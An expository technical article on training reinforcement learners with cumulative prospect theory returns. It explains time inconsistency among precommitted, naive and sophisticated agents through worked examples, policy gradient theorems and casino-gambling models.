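# Precommitted, naive or sophisticated: how training on prospect-theory returns shapes a reinforcement learner's behaviour over time

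## Prospect-theory returns and three ways to treat one's own plan

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. It covers habits that the older theory of expected utility has difficulty explaining, such as buying both lottery tickets and insurance, or minding a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, the agent, tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The standard methods maximise the average reward. Since 2016, a small line of work has replaced the average with the prospect-theory score, usually on the grounds that people will live with the results and do not judge outcomes by averages.

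An agent that uses the new score can rank one plan highest at the start of a task and a different plan highest halfway through, even if nothing unforeseen has happened in between. This is called time inconsistency, and economists distinguish three responses to it. A precommitted agent carries out the plan that was best at the start, even when it would now choose differently. A naive agent makes a new best plan at each state and wrongly assumes that it will stick to it. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts its own later choices and picks the best action given them. These words need not imply anything mental when the agent is a program, which "prefers" a plan if the plan gets the higher score.

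### The score

Reinforcement-learning tasks often come in episodes, such as one game or one day of trading. At each step the agent is in some state, and its policy gives the probability of each action there. The action it takes brings a reward and leads to a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards collected over one episode. Most tasks involve chance, so a policy yields a distribution of returns, and one has to decide how to reduce it to a single number.

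Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised their theory into the cumulative form that gives this number, the CPT value. It uses a reference point to separate gains from losses. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, Prashanth, Jie and colleagues trained a traffic-light controller with the delay under lights on a preset schedule as the reference, so a shorter wait counted as a gain. Gains and losses then pass through separate utility functions. In Tversky and Kahneman's version, a gain of size y is worth y to the power 0.88, and a loss of the same size counts 2.25 times as much. Finally, a weighting function w distorts the probability of doing at least this well (or this badly).

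Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, write the CPT value of a random return X as

$$\mathbb{C}(X)=\int_0^{\infty} w_+\big(P(u^+(X)>z)\big)\,dz-\int_0^{\infty} w_-\big(P(u^-(X)>z)\big)\,dz$$

Here u⁺ is the utility of a gain (zero for losses), u⁻ is the size of the displeasure from a loss (zero for gains), and w₊ and w₋ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. The quantity inside w₊ is the probability that the gain's utility exceeds a level z. Integrating these probabilities over all z without distortion would give the expected value of u⁺, but w₊ distorts each one before the integration, as w₋ does for losses. If the weighting functions leave probabilities unchanged and utility is linear, the formula reduces to the ordinary expected return.

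Tversky and Kahneman used a one-parameter curve for w:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

with a median estimate for γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The curve lies above the true probability for rare events and below it for moderate and likely ones. It applies to cumulative probabilities, which is easiest to see in their own example of a die. The player wins the number shown if it is even and pays it if it is odd. Each face has probability 1/6. The weight on winning 6 is w(1/6), about 0.24. The weight on winning 4 is w(1/3) minus w(1/6), only about 0.10, and the weight on winning 2 is smaller again, about 0.08. So the best outcome gets far more than its share and the middling ones get less, although all are equally likely. With the median estimates throughout, the game scores about −1.4, even though its average payoff is a gain of half a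 dollar. Most of that comes from the factor 2.25 on losses.

These estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. The broad pattern held for 22 of the 25, who were risk-seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses and risk-averse for likely gains and unlikely losses. The exact shape of the curve is less certain. Tversky and Kahneman considered it a reasonable approximation for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, but noted that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. The value 0.61 is a convenient standard, but its second decimal is not reliable.

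Much of the evidence about trained agents uses a simpler score, conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the mean return over the worst tenth of episodes. Lepel and Barakat list CVaR as a special case of the CPT value, but it has no reference point and gives extra weight only to bad outcomes, not to rare large gains.

Prashanth and colleagues, like Lepel and Barakat, apply the CPT value once, to the complete return as seen from the start of the episode. Lepel and Barakat test this whole-episode objective in a task with a single decision. One version offered a sure gain of 2 or an even chance of gaining 5, and the other offered a sure loss of 2 or an even chance of losing 5. Training on the average return produced a policy that gambled for the gain. Training on the CPT value produced a policy that took the sure gain and, with the same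 parameters, gambled to avoid the sure loss. Time inconsistency cannot show up in this task because there is no later moment at which to choose again, but two decisions in a row are enough to reveal it.

### One problem, three agents

Suppose an agent starts in state A, where it can either take a sure 20 and finish or continue. Continuing leads to state B with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. At B, the agent can take a sure 100 or a gamble that pays 180 with probability one half and nothing otherwise. Let utility be linear, the reference point zero, and w₊ the Tversky-Kahneman probability weighting function for gains with parameter 0.61. No return is a loss, so only w₊ matters.

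From A, the plan "enter, then gamble" pays 180 with probability 0.05, so its CPT value is 180 × w(0.05) = 180 × 0.132, or about 23.7. The plan "enter, then take the 100" pays 100 with probability 0.1, so its value is 100 × w(0.1) = 100 × 0.186, or about 18.6. The sure 20 is worth 20, so entering with the intention to gamble has the highest CPT value.

Now suppose the agent has entered and reached B, where it can take a certain 100 or an even chance of 180. The gamble is worth 180 × w(0.5) = 180 × 0.421 ≈ 75.7, so the certain 100 is worth more.

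| Agent | Choice at A | Choice at B | Possible returns | CPT value from A | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | enters | gambles | 180 with probability 0.05, otherwise 0 | 23.7 | 9 |
| Naive | enters | takes the 100 | 100 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 18.6 | 10 |
| Sophisticated | takes the 20 | would take the 100 | 20 for certain | 20 | 20 |

The precommitted agent follows the plan that looked best from A. The naive agent enters to take the gamble but declines it at B. It therefore ends up with the option that scored lowest of the three at A, even though it made the top-scoring choice at every step. The sophisticated agent works out that it would take the 100 at B, so entering is worth only 18.6, and it takes the 20 instead.

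The precommitted agent has the highest CPT value but the lowest average return, and the sophisticated agent has the highest average return. This ordering is specific to this example, where entering is a poor bet on average and is attractive only because CPT overweights a 5% chance. But it shows that which agent does best depends on the score used and on the evaluation point, the moment from which the distribution of returns is scored.

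The numbers need to fall in the right range for all three agents to come apart. With a sure amount at A above 23.7, all of them take it. Below 18.6, all of them enter, and the naive and the sophisticated agent then behave identically. The utility function matters too. If one puts back Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, the sure 20 beats both plans for entering and the three agents agree again, though a sure 17 would once more separate them. So an observer can watch two agents of different types for a long time and see no difference. (The comparison also covers deterministic plans only; a plan that randomises at A can score slightly higher than 23.7.)

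### Why the ranking flips

The prizes and the gamble's odds are the same at A and B, but only the calculation at A includes the 0.1 chance of reaching B.

Gambling instead of taking the 100 halves the true probability of a prize at both points, from 10% to 5% at A and from certainty to 50% at B. The curve w is quite insensitive at low probabilities, so w(0.05) is still 71% of w(0.1), while w(0.5) is only 42% of w(1). The gamble's prize is 1.8 times the sure one, so the gamble is preferred whenever it keeps more than 56% of the weight, which it does at A but not at B.

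The general condition is easy to write down for choices of this shape. Let p be the chance of reaching the second decision, q the chance that the gamble then succeeds, x the gamble's prize and y the smaller sure one. The agent plans to gamble and later refuses whenever

$$w(q)<\frac{y}{x}<\frac{w(pq)}{w(p)}$$

With undistorted probabilities, the two outer terms both equal q, so no value of y/x fits between them. The terms are also equal to each other for any power function, w(p) = pᵃ. For every other weighting curve, they differ for some p and q, and one can then choose prizes that produce a reversal in one direction or the other.

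Curved utility alone would not make an agent's plans inconsistent over time, provided the agent keeps judging the return of the whole episode against the same reference point. In longer tasks, this means it has to count the reward collected so far. Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2019) explain in *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* that an expected utility seen from the start is the average of the expected utilities seen from each later point, so a plan that maximises the first also maximises the later ones it leads to. Probability distortion breaks this averaging. They attribute this to the conditional probability of an event changing as events unfold, so that a nonlinear w distorts the same event by a different amount at each moment.

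It also causes a problem for most reinforcement learning methods, which rely on the Bellman equation to build the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Lepel and Barakat state that the CPT value of a return satisfies no such equation. The example illustrates the problem, since the best choice at B is the 100 but the best plan from A does not include it.

It is debatable whether the agent makes a mistake by switching at B. The case for switching is that the 90% risk of getting nothing has passed, and only what can still happen should count. The case against, which Barberis takes from the economist Machina, is that this ignores a risk the agent did bear, even though the bad outcome didn't happen. On that view, the value of reaching B always included having got there against the odds, and the later choice should respect that. Huang and colleagues don't take a side,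 because they regard time-inconsistent models as largely descriptive. Such models can describe how each type behaves but can't recommend one, since no strategy is optimal from every moment at once. That seems right for the running example, where each agent does what its own definition of "best" requires.

### Strotz's consumer and Barberis's gambler

The three responses are older than the theory of weighted probabilities. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who has a fixed stock to consume over time, faces no risk, and chooses the plan that looks best today. The person discounts future satisfaction by a function λ of how far away it lies. Strotz found that someone free to reconsider later would generally not stick to the plan, even if every expectation were borne out. The exception is a constant discount rate, λ(t) = kᵗ, under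 which the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957.

As with the condition on w, a plan remains preferred if the ratio between two weights stays constant as the decision approaches. Only constant-rate discounting meets this condition for delays, and only power functions meet it for single-prize gambles.

Strotz called a person who does not notice the problem a "spendthrift", who always plans to start saving next month. People who do notice can precommit, by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz's examples include insurance policies, Christmas savings clubs and joining the army. Or they can choose the best plan among those they will follow through, which Strotz called consistent planning. He thought precommitment was better where it was available, and that it was not more common because people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities.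 Strotz also treated the person at different dates as different people ("The individual over time is an infinity of individuals"). Later writers kept this idea, and describe a sophisticated agent's policy as an equilibrium between successive selves, in which no later self wants to deviate given what the others do.

*A Model of Casino Gambling* (Barberis, 2009; published in *Management Science* in 2012) takes the labels naive and sophisticated from the literature on hyperbolic discounting, where people discount steeply at first and more gently later, and applies them to gamblers who weight probabilities. Its casino offers up to five bets in a row, each with an even chance of winning or losing $10. The gambler may leave after any bet and judges a visit by the CPT value of his total winnings, taking the money he arrived with as the reference point.

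On arrival, a gambler has a 1/32 chance of winning five bets in a row. At γ = 0.61, w inflates this probability to about three times its size, so he plans to keep going for the chance of winning all five. After four wins, the chance of winning the fifth is 1/2, which w shrinks, so he leaves with $40. This is the same choice as at B, within a larger problem. The reverse happens with losses. On arrival, he plans to stop once he is behind, to avoid a rare large loss. Once he is behind, a further loss is no longer rare, so he plays on.

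Barberis solved the model numerically for 8,000 combinations of the three preference parameters. The naive gambler entered the casino for 1,813 of them. In 1,021 of those cases he planned to continue while winning and stop when losing, but every time he did roughly the opposite. A sophisticated gambler who could not commit to a plan entered for only 753 combinations, all far from Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, because he foresaw that he would abandon it. The precommitted gambler entered in the same 1,813 cases as the naive one and kept to his plan, perhaps by bringing little cash and leaving his bank card at home.

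At the median estimates, the naive gambler does not enter a five-round casino. Barberis proved that the gambler does enter if there are at least 26 rounds, but the proof leaves open whether he would enter a somewhat shorter casino. These results are consequences of a model, and Barberis's evidence for the bank-card trick was anecdotal. Barberis also stressed that the weights do not reflect mistaken beliefs, since the gambler knows that the chance is 1/32. A program could likewise estimate every probability perfectly and still apply the weights, so better estimates would not make it time-consistent.

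Later work keeps the three types but varies the setting. He, Hu and colleagues, who study the same casino mathematically, say that the naive gambler's actual strategy often differs dramatically from the one planned at the outset. *A Casino Gambling Model Under Cumulative Prospect Theory* lets the gambler randomise and again attributes the inconsistency to probability weighting. *Dynamic Portfolio Selection and Asset Pricing Under Neo-Additive Probability Weighting* studies investors instead of gamblers. Its sophisticated investor is less willing to buy shares than the precommitted or naive investor, much as the sophisticated agent at A declines to enter.

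How differently the types behave depends on the assumptions. Huang and colleagues recount two results by Ebert and Strack, in which a naive agent never stops gambling and a sophisticated one never starts. Huang and colleagues then show that with a different price process and other weighting curves, both agents may start and later stop at some threshold. It is therefore too strong to predict in general that sophisticated agents abstain.

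### From types of people to trained policies

Barberis had to compute the behaviour of his three gamblers in different ways, and the differences carry over to machines. For the precommitted gambler, he scored every complete plan at the casino entrance and kept the best. For the naive one, he repeated that search at each point of the evening and used only the first move of the result. For the sophisticated one, he worked backwards from the last bet, taking each later choice as given. Training on whole-episode returns most resembles the precommitted computation, replanning while acting resembles the naive one, and methods that update one state from the next resemble the sophisticated one at least a little. None of these methods requires the program to be aware of anything. A precommitted person needs a device to hold him to his plan, but a policy that no longer learns and never replans may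 keep to its plan because it never computes the comparison at B.

The resemblance between algorithms and types gives only a first guess at whether a policy trained on prospect-theory returns will enter and gamble, enter and take the 100, or take the 20. Theorems can establish what a fully optimised policy would do under a given objective and with given information, but real training may stop well short of the optimum. Problems as small as the one above can be checked exactly by hand. Simulations show what particular algorithms learned in particular environments, and records of human choices show how hard it is to infer a type from behaviour. With language-model agents, it is often unclear which quantity the training scored, or from which moment.

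## What is proved about training on whole episodes

When a developer trains a policy on the running example with a whole-episode objective, the training program runs many episodes from A and records how often each return occurs. It then computes the CPT value of this recorded distribution and adjusts the policy's parameters, which set its action probabilities, to raise that value. The choice at B affects this calculation only through the final returns. The program never computes which choice has the higher CPT value for an agent already at B.

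The developer then freezes the parameters and deploys the agent. At B, the policy only samples an action from the probabilities it learned in training. If training found the best plan from A, the agent carries it out, as a precommitted agent would. Prashanth and colleagues did this in their traffic experiment, training for 200 rounds and then fixing the policy before running 100 test simulations.

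This argument follows almost directly from the definitions, but it holds only if training has found the best plan. Most of the mathematics is about that condition.

### Prashanth's perturbation method

Prashanth and colleagues, who say they were the first to combine cumulative prospect theory (CPT) with reinforcement learning, first had to work out how to estimate a CPT value from a sample of episodes. Their method sorts the returns and weights each one by its rank. If 5 episodes in 100 end with 180 and the rest with nothing, the five together get a weight of w(0.05), about 0.13.

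Such an estimate is biased in small samples because w is curved. In a batch of 20 episodes of "enter, then gamble", the prize of 180 turns up once on average, but in 36% of batches it doesn't turn up at all. The estimate averages about 18.5 over many such batches, while the true value is 23.7. Because 18.5 is below the sure 20, a learner that relied on small batches would tend to rank the plans wrongly.

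More episodes reduce the error, at a rate that depends on how steep w is. If the steepness of w is bounded, halving the error takes about four times as many episodes, as in ordinary averaging. The curves that best fit people's choices are infinitely steep at 0 and 1, and Prashanth and colleagues prove a weaker bound for them. Under that bound, with the parameter 0.61, halving the error takes nearly ten times as many episodes.

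To improve the policy, their algorithm changes all parameters θ at once by a small random amount. It runs one batch of episodes with θ + δΔ and another with θ − δΔ, where δ is a small number and Δ a random list of +1s and −1s. The estimated slope for parameter i is

$$\widehat{\nabla}_i=\frac{\widehat{\mathbb{C}}(\theta+\delta\Delta)-\widehat{\mathbb{C}}(\theta-\delta\Delta)}{2\,\delta\,\Delta_i}$$

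where Ĉ is the estimated CPT value. The algorithm takes a small step along this slope and repeats. It needs nothing but the scores of whole batches, so it would work for any random quantity that depends on parameters.

Dividing by δ magnifies the bias, and δ has to shrink during training, so the batches have to grow fast enough to compensate. Prashanth and colleagues prove that if they do, and if the CPT value varies smoothly with the parameters, the parameters converge to the set of points where the slope is zero (or where it points out of the permitted range). In the traffic task, the resulting policy had a higher CPT value than policies trained on the average delay or on utilities without probability weighting, as one would hope, since only this policy was trained on the measure used in the test.

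The method scales poorly to neural networks because a single random perturbation gives little information about any one parameter when there are many.

### The policy gradient theorem

Lepel and Barakat avoid perturbations by working out the slope directly. Write R for the return of an episode, and π_θ(a_t | h_t) for the probability that the policy gives to the action a_t after the history h_t. Their theorem states that the gradient of the whole-episode objective J is

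$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi(R)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

with

$$\phi(v)=\int_0^{u^+(v)}w_+'\big(P(u^+(R')>z)\big)\,dz-\int_0^{u^-(v)}w_-'\big(P(u^-(R')>z)\big)\,dz$$

Here w′ is the slope of the weighting function and R′ is the return of another, independent episode under the same policy. The theorem assumes continuous utilities, differentiable weighting functions, episodes of limited length, and a policy that gives every action a positive probability.

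The first formula is the usual policy gradient with the return R replaced by φ(R). The sum over t points in the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely. The formula multiplies this sum by φ(R), so every action in the episode gets the same multiplier.

The derivation is short when there are few possible returns. If the agent always enters at A, the possible returns are 0, 100 and 180, and the CPT value is

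$$100\,w\big(P(R\ge100)\big)+80\,w\big(P(R\ge180)\big)$$

A change in the policy affects only the two probabilities. By the chain rule, the first term changes by 100 times the slope of w at P(R ≥ 100) times the change in that probability. The second changes in the same way, with 80 and P(R ≥ 180). As is standard for policy gradients, we can write the change in each probability as an average over episodes. The total weight on an episode, once the two averages are combined, is φ. An episode that returned 100 gets weight 100 × w′(P(R ≥ 100)), and one that returned 180 gets that amount plus 80 × w′(P(R ≥ 180)).

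φ(R) measures how much the CPT value would rise if that return became slightly more likely. It depends on how common such returns already are under the current policy, so the credit for a return of 180 changes as the policy changes. With undistorted probabilities and linear utility, w′ is 1 everywhere, φ(R) equals R, and the theorem reduces to the ordinary one.

To estimate φ, Lepel and Barakat run n extra episodes, convert their returns into utilities and sort these from the smallest, Y₁, to the largest, Yₙ. With Y₀ = 0, the gain part for an episode with utility v is

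$$\hat\phi(v)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}w'\Big(\frac{n-k}{n}\Big)\big(Y_{k+1}-Y_k\big)+w'\Big(\frac{n-K}{n}\Big)\big(v-Y_K\big)$$

where K is the number of sorted utilities that are no larger than v. The fraction (n − k)/n is the share of episodes that did better than Y_k, so the sum replaces the true probabilities in φ by observed ones. The loss part works in the same way. Suppose 20 extra episodes gave eighteen zeros, one 100 and one 180. The estimate for a return of 100 is then 100 × w′(0.1), about 91, and for 180 it is about 199. Apart from the sorting, the procedure is an ordinary policy gradient.

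### Credit at B

We can use the theorem to trace the learner's behaviour in the running example. Suppose the agent always enters at A and gambles at B with probability g. Then P(R ≥ 100) is 0.1 − 0.05g and P(R ≥ 180) is 0.05g. Taking the 100 gets credit φ(100), while gambling gets φ(180) half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of φ(180)/2. An update makes the choice with the larger average credit more likely.

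| Episodes start at | Share of gambles at B | Credit for taking the 100 | Average credit for gambling | Direction of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 107.5 | 132.3 | more gambling |
| A | 80% | 121.9 | 122.0 | almost none |
| A | 100% | 135.0 | 121.5 | less gambling |
| B | 50% | 73.0 | 59.4 | less gambling |

The top and bottom rows describe the same policy at B and differ only in the probability of reaching B, which is 0.1 in one and 1 in the other. When episodes start at A, a return of 180 is rare, and w is very steep at small probabilities, so the credit for a 180 is large. When every episode starts at B, a quarter of all episodes end with 180 under this policy, and w is much flatter at that probability. The updates then favour the 100 at every mixture, so the learner ends up taking it.

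When episodes start at A, the learner settles on a mixture because training pushes it away from both pure policies. If the agent always gambles, the only episodes that do better than nothing are the 5% that win 180. Both prizes are then credited at the same slope of w, so only their averages matter, and the 100 beats the gamble's average of 90. If the agent always takes the 100, a 180 never occurs, and w is infinitely steep at zero, so a little gambling gets a huge credit. Between these extremes, the advantage of gambling shrinks steadily as g grows and reaches zero at about g = 0.8.

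At g = 0.8 the CPT value from A is 100 × w(0.06) + 80 × w(0.04) = 14.4 + 9.4, or about 23.8, slightly more than the 23.7 for always gambling. Mixing at A as well raises the value a little further. If the learner enters in about 85% of episodes and gambles at B about nine times in ten, the value is about 24.5, because the sure 20 becomes another fairly unlikely prize and w overweights those.

The precommitted agent in the running example therefore chooses randomly at B, with the odds fixed in advance. Evaluated from B, gambling 80% of the time is worth only 77, against 100 for the sure prize, but the frozen policy still gambles at that rate. An observer needs several visits to tell this agent from a naive one, because it takes the 100 on one visit in five, while a naive agent takes it every time.

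### Optimal policies that have to be random

In the running example the randomness brings a small gain. Lepel and Barakat prove that it can be indispensable, in the sense that no deterministic policy is optimal, even one that remembers everything that has happened. Their counterexample has a single decision. One action pays 1 for certain, and the other pays 1.5 or nothing with equal chances. Utility is linear, and the weighting function is made of two straight pieces:

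$$w(p)=\begin{cases}5p & \text{if } p\le 0.1\\[2pt] \tfrac12+\tfrac59\,(p-0.1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The best tenth of outcomes thus carries half of the total weight. Let q be the probability of choosing the gamble. The agent gets at least 1 with probability 1 − q/2 and gets 1.5 with probability q/2, so the CPT value is

$$w\big(1-\tfrac q2\big)+\tfrac12\,w\big(\tfrac q2\big)$$

Always taking the sure payment gives 1, and always gambling gives 13/12, or about 1.08. Gambling with probability q = 0.2 gives more than either, 43/36 or about 1.19. At that probability a tenth of all episodes win 1.5, so the winners make up the whole tenth that gets the extra weight. Gambling more often still lowers the chance of getting at least 1, but the additional winners fall on the flatter part of the curve, where they add less weight.

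The curve is contrived, with a sharp corner at 0.1, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a deterministic optimum always exists. Prashanth and colleagues had already noted in 2016 that an optimal policy need not be deterministic, and cited an earlier organ-transplant example. The need for randomness comes from the probability weighting, not the utility function. Without weighting, a deterministic optimum exists as long as the policy can depend on the reward collected so far. Lepel and Barakat say it is an open question whether some curved weighting functions also guarantee a deterministic optimum.

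They also ran their algorithm on this problem, a hundred times for each batch size. The learned policies came close to the optimal mixture, which takes the sure payment 80% of the time. Policies trained with small batches gambled somewhat too often, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size.

### How far the guarantees reach

Lepel and Barakat's result for estimating the gradient at one fixed policy is about as good as could be expected. The number of episodes needed to come within an error ε with high probability grows like 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, while in the perturbation method it grows with the number itself. In simulations on square grids with sides of 3, 5 and 9 cells, Lepel and Barakat's method held up better than the perturbation method as the grid grew.

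If the step sizes shrink, the batches grow and the parameters stay bounded, the parameters provably converge to the set of stationary points, where the gradient is zero. With fixed step and batch sizes, about 1/ε⁴ episodes in total are provably enough to reach a policy whose gradient is smaller than ε, so halving ε takes about sixteen times as many episodes.

A stationary point can be far from the best plan, as the running example shows. Suppose the agent always gambles at B and enters at A with probability e. At e = 0 the agent always takes the 20, and the CPT value is 20. The value falls to 19.8 at e = 0.01, rises to 20.3 at e = 0.1, and reaches about 24.5 near e = 0.85. A gradient method follows the local slope, so training that starts with an entry rate below about 1% will drive that rate towards zero. This outcome satisfies the convergence theorem. The trained agent then takes the 20,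 as the sophisticated agent does, although its training did not involve predicting later choices.

The steepness of w causes another difficulty. The bounds require the slope of w to change at a limited rate, and the Tversky-Kahneman curve violates this at both ends. The problem is a practical one too. In the sorted-return formula, an episode that did better than all n extra episodes gets a term with w′(0), which is infinite. Lepel and Barakat propose to use only the part of the curve between a small cut-off c and 1 − c, stretched to cover the whole range:

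$$w_c(p)=\frac{w\big(c+(1-2c)\,p\big)-w(c)}{w(1-c)-w(c)}$$

This repairs the proof but changes the preferences. With c = 0.01, "enter, then gamble" is worth about 18.5 from A. The sure 20 is now the best of the three deterministic plans, and the precommitted agent no longer enters. With c = 0.001, the same plan is worth about 22.1 and the agent enters again. Predicting a trained agent's behaviour therefore requires knowing the cut-off as well as the 0.61. The smaller cut-off stays closer to the original curve, but the slope then changes about twenty times as fast near the ends, and the number of episodes in the bound grows with the square of that rate. The bound gives a sufficient number of episodes, and fewer may be enough in practice.

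### Where the episodes start

So far every episode has started at A. Training programs often start episodes in several places, for instance to give the policy practice in situations it would rarely reach by itself. In a small problem like this one, extra starts at B can change which choice is best there under a CPT objective, but not under an average-return objective.

Suppose half the episodes start at A, where the agent always enters, and half start at B. The policy depends only on the current state, so at B the agent has to make the same choice however it got there. Two natural ways to score the policy are to pool the returns of all episodes and compute a single CPT value, or to compute a CPT value for each starting state and average the two.

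| Choice at B | CPT value, starts at A | CPT value, starts at B | CPT value of all returns pooled | Average of the two CPT values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 23.7 | 75.7 | 54.9 | 49.7 |
| Take the 100 | 18.6 | 100 | 44.7 | 59.3 |

In the pooled version, an episode reaches B with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Gambling therefore wins 180 with probability 0.275 and is worth 180 × w(0.275), or 54.9. Taking the 100 is worth 100 × w(0.55), or 44.7. Pooling favours the gamble and averaging favours the sure 100, although the episodes are the same in both cases. (A mixture does slightly better again under pooling. Gambling about 70% of the time gives 55.3.)

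The pooled score puts the evaluation point before the starting state is drawn, so starting at B counts as luck, like reaching it from A. The averaged score puts it just after the draw, when an agent that starts at B already has the 100 within reach. A policy trained on the pooled score is still precommitted, but to a plan made before the draw, and it will gamble even in episodes that begin at B.

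The objective of Lepel and Barakat pools. They draw the starting state at random as part of each episode, and their algorithm sorts all the returns together. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, write an objective that averages:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{S_0\sim\rho_0,\,A_0\sim\pi}\big[\beta\,[Z^\pi(S_0,A_0)]\big]$$

Z is the return that follows from a starting state S₀ and a first action A₀, and β is a risk measure that distorts probabilities as w does but has no reference point. The expectation is outside β, so each combination of starting state and first action gets its own score, and an agent gains nothing by randomising at A. The mixture worth 24.5 under the other objective would score only the weighted average of entering and of taking the 20. Zhou and colleagues describe their objective in words as the risk measure of the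 accumulated return over the whole trajectory, given the distribution of starting states, which readers could easily mistake for the pooled version.

The result also depends on how many episodes start at B. Under averaging, the sure 100 has the higher value once more than about 17% of them do. Under pooling, the gamble has the higher value until nearly 89% do. Prashanth and colleagues define their episodic objective for one fixed starting state, where the question does not arise. But in their traffic experiment they computed a separate CPT value for the road users on each path through the network and then took a weighted average, so they pooled within paths and averaged across them. In the example, whether the agent gambles depends on whether the program sorts returns in one list or in several.

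### From the theorems to a trained network

The proofs describe an idealised version of the algorithm. They assume finitely many states and actions, and the limit theorem assumes that batch size grows without bound. In their experiments, Lepel and Barakat used batches of 5 to 32 episodes in most cases, and the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step, instead of plain gradient steps. They also used the same episodes to estimate φ and the gradient, whereas the theorem assumes separate ones. The weighting function in the experiment on random policies has a corner, so it falls outside the assumptions too. The method still found the right mixture in that experiment, but the evidence for how networks behave under this objective comes from simulations. The theorems mainly explain why one might expect those results.

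Even a perfectly optimised policy is precommitted only in the situations that training covered. Suppose the best plan is to take the 20 at A, as with the cut-off of 0.01. The agent then never reaches B, so its choice there affects no return and no update corrects it. If someone later places the agent at B, its choice depends on how the network was initialised and what it learned in other states. A policy that learned to gamble at B because B was rare also keeps gambling when a new deployment makes B common, since nothing recomputes φ after the parameters are frozen.

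The plans a policy can carry out also depend on its inputs. In the running example, the agent has collected no reward by the time it reaches B, so the state is enough. In longer tasks, the best plan from the start may require different actions in the same state, depending on the reward so far. A policy without that reward as an input cannot carry out such a plan, however well it is trained.

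## What is proved about the information a policy needs

A policy may need to observe the reward collected so far, as well as the state, to carry out the plan that is best when judged from the start. An agent that replans halfway through needs even more information, because it must also know why the original plan looked best.

### A bet that depends on the total

In an example task with two steps, the agent first gains or loses 100 with equal chances, then either stops or takes a fair bet of another 100. Its utility is Tversky and Kahneman's, with exponent 0.88 and a loss factor of 2.25, and its reference point is the money it had at the start. There is no probability weighting.

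After a gain, stopping is worth 57.5. Betting leads to 200 or 0 and is worth 53.0, so the agent should stop. After a loss, stopping is worth −129.5. Betting leads to 0 or −200 and is worth −119.1, so the agent should bet.

| Policy | After a gain | After a loss | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes the total | stops | bets | −30.8 |
| Does not observe it | bets | bets | −33.1 |
| Does not observe it | stops | stops | −36.0 |

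A policy that does not observe the total has to treat the gain and the loss alike. Betting some of the time gives a value between those in the last two rows, because without weighting the score is linear in the probability of betting. This policy does best by always betting.

This agent is precommitted rather than naive, though handicapped, because it carries out the plan that is best from the start among those it can express. Its developer still trains it on complete returns, so the first 100 counts in every update even though the policy's input leaves it out. An agent that forgot the total and scored the second bet on its own, as a gain or loss of 100 from its current position, would get −36.0 for betting and 0 for stopping, so it would never bet. If an agent bets after a gain, the cause may therefore be a missing input rather than replanning.

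State augmentation means adding a summary of the past to what the policy observes. Here, with the accumulated reward added, the policy can carry out the best plan, and an agent that replans after the first step chooses the same plan, because expected utility with a fixed reference point is consistent over time. The precommitted, naive and sophisticated agents all stop after a gain and bet after a loss.

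### Why state, time and total are enough

For some utility functions, a policy does not need the total reward so far. Lepel and Barakat cite a result by Bäuerle and Rieder that, without probability weighting, only straight lines and exponentials among continuous, increasing utilities guarantee that some policy using just state and time is optimal. With an exponential utility, past reward multiplies the variable part of every remaining outcome's utility by the same factor, so the ranking of those outcomes does not change.

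Probability weighting removes this guarantee. Lepel and Barakat prove this with an example that uses the utility 1 − e^(−x/2) and the two-piece weighting function that gives the best tenth of outcomes half the weight. An episode first pays 1 or 0 with equal chances. The policy then chooses between a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 2 or 0 with equal chances. The best policy that ignores the first reward gambles 40% of the time and scores about 0.616. A policy that observes the first reward can score about 0.625 by gambling 40% of the time after receiving 1 and never after receiving 0.

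Both policies reach the top return of 3 in exactly a tenth of episodes, and that tenth gets the extra weight. But the first policy also gambles after a 0, when a return of 3 is out of reach and the gamble loses more than it gains. The gap between the two policies is only about 1.4%.

The positive result is broader. For every policy, however it uses the past, there is one that uses only the state, the time and the accumulated reward and produces exactly the same distribution of returns. The proof constructs it. Let Z_t be the reward accumulated before step t. The old policy may act differently after two histories that lead to the same state s with the same total z. The new policy takes each action there with the old policy's average frequency:

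$$\bar\pi_t(a\mid s,z)=P_\pi\big(a_t=a\mid s_t=s,\;Z_t=z\big)$$

Both policies start in the same state with a total of zero. Suppose that at step t they have the same probability of reaching each pair of state and total. By construction, they also have the same probability of taking each action there. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the new total is the old one plus the reward just earned. So the two policies also have the same probability of reaching each pair at step t + 1, and so on until the end. The final total is the return, so both policies have the same distribution of returns.

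Suppose, for example, that two routes lead equally often to the same state with the same total reward so far, and that the old policy always bets after one route and never after the other. The new policy tosses a coin to decide whether to bet. It gets the same score as the old policy because the score depends only on how often each return occurs.

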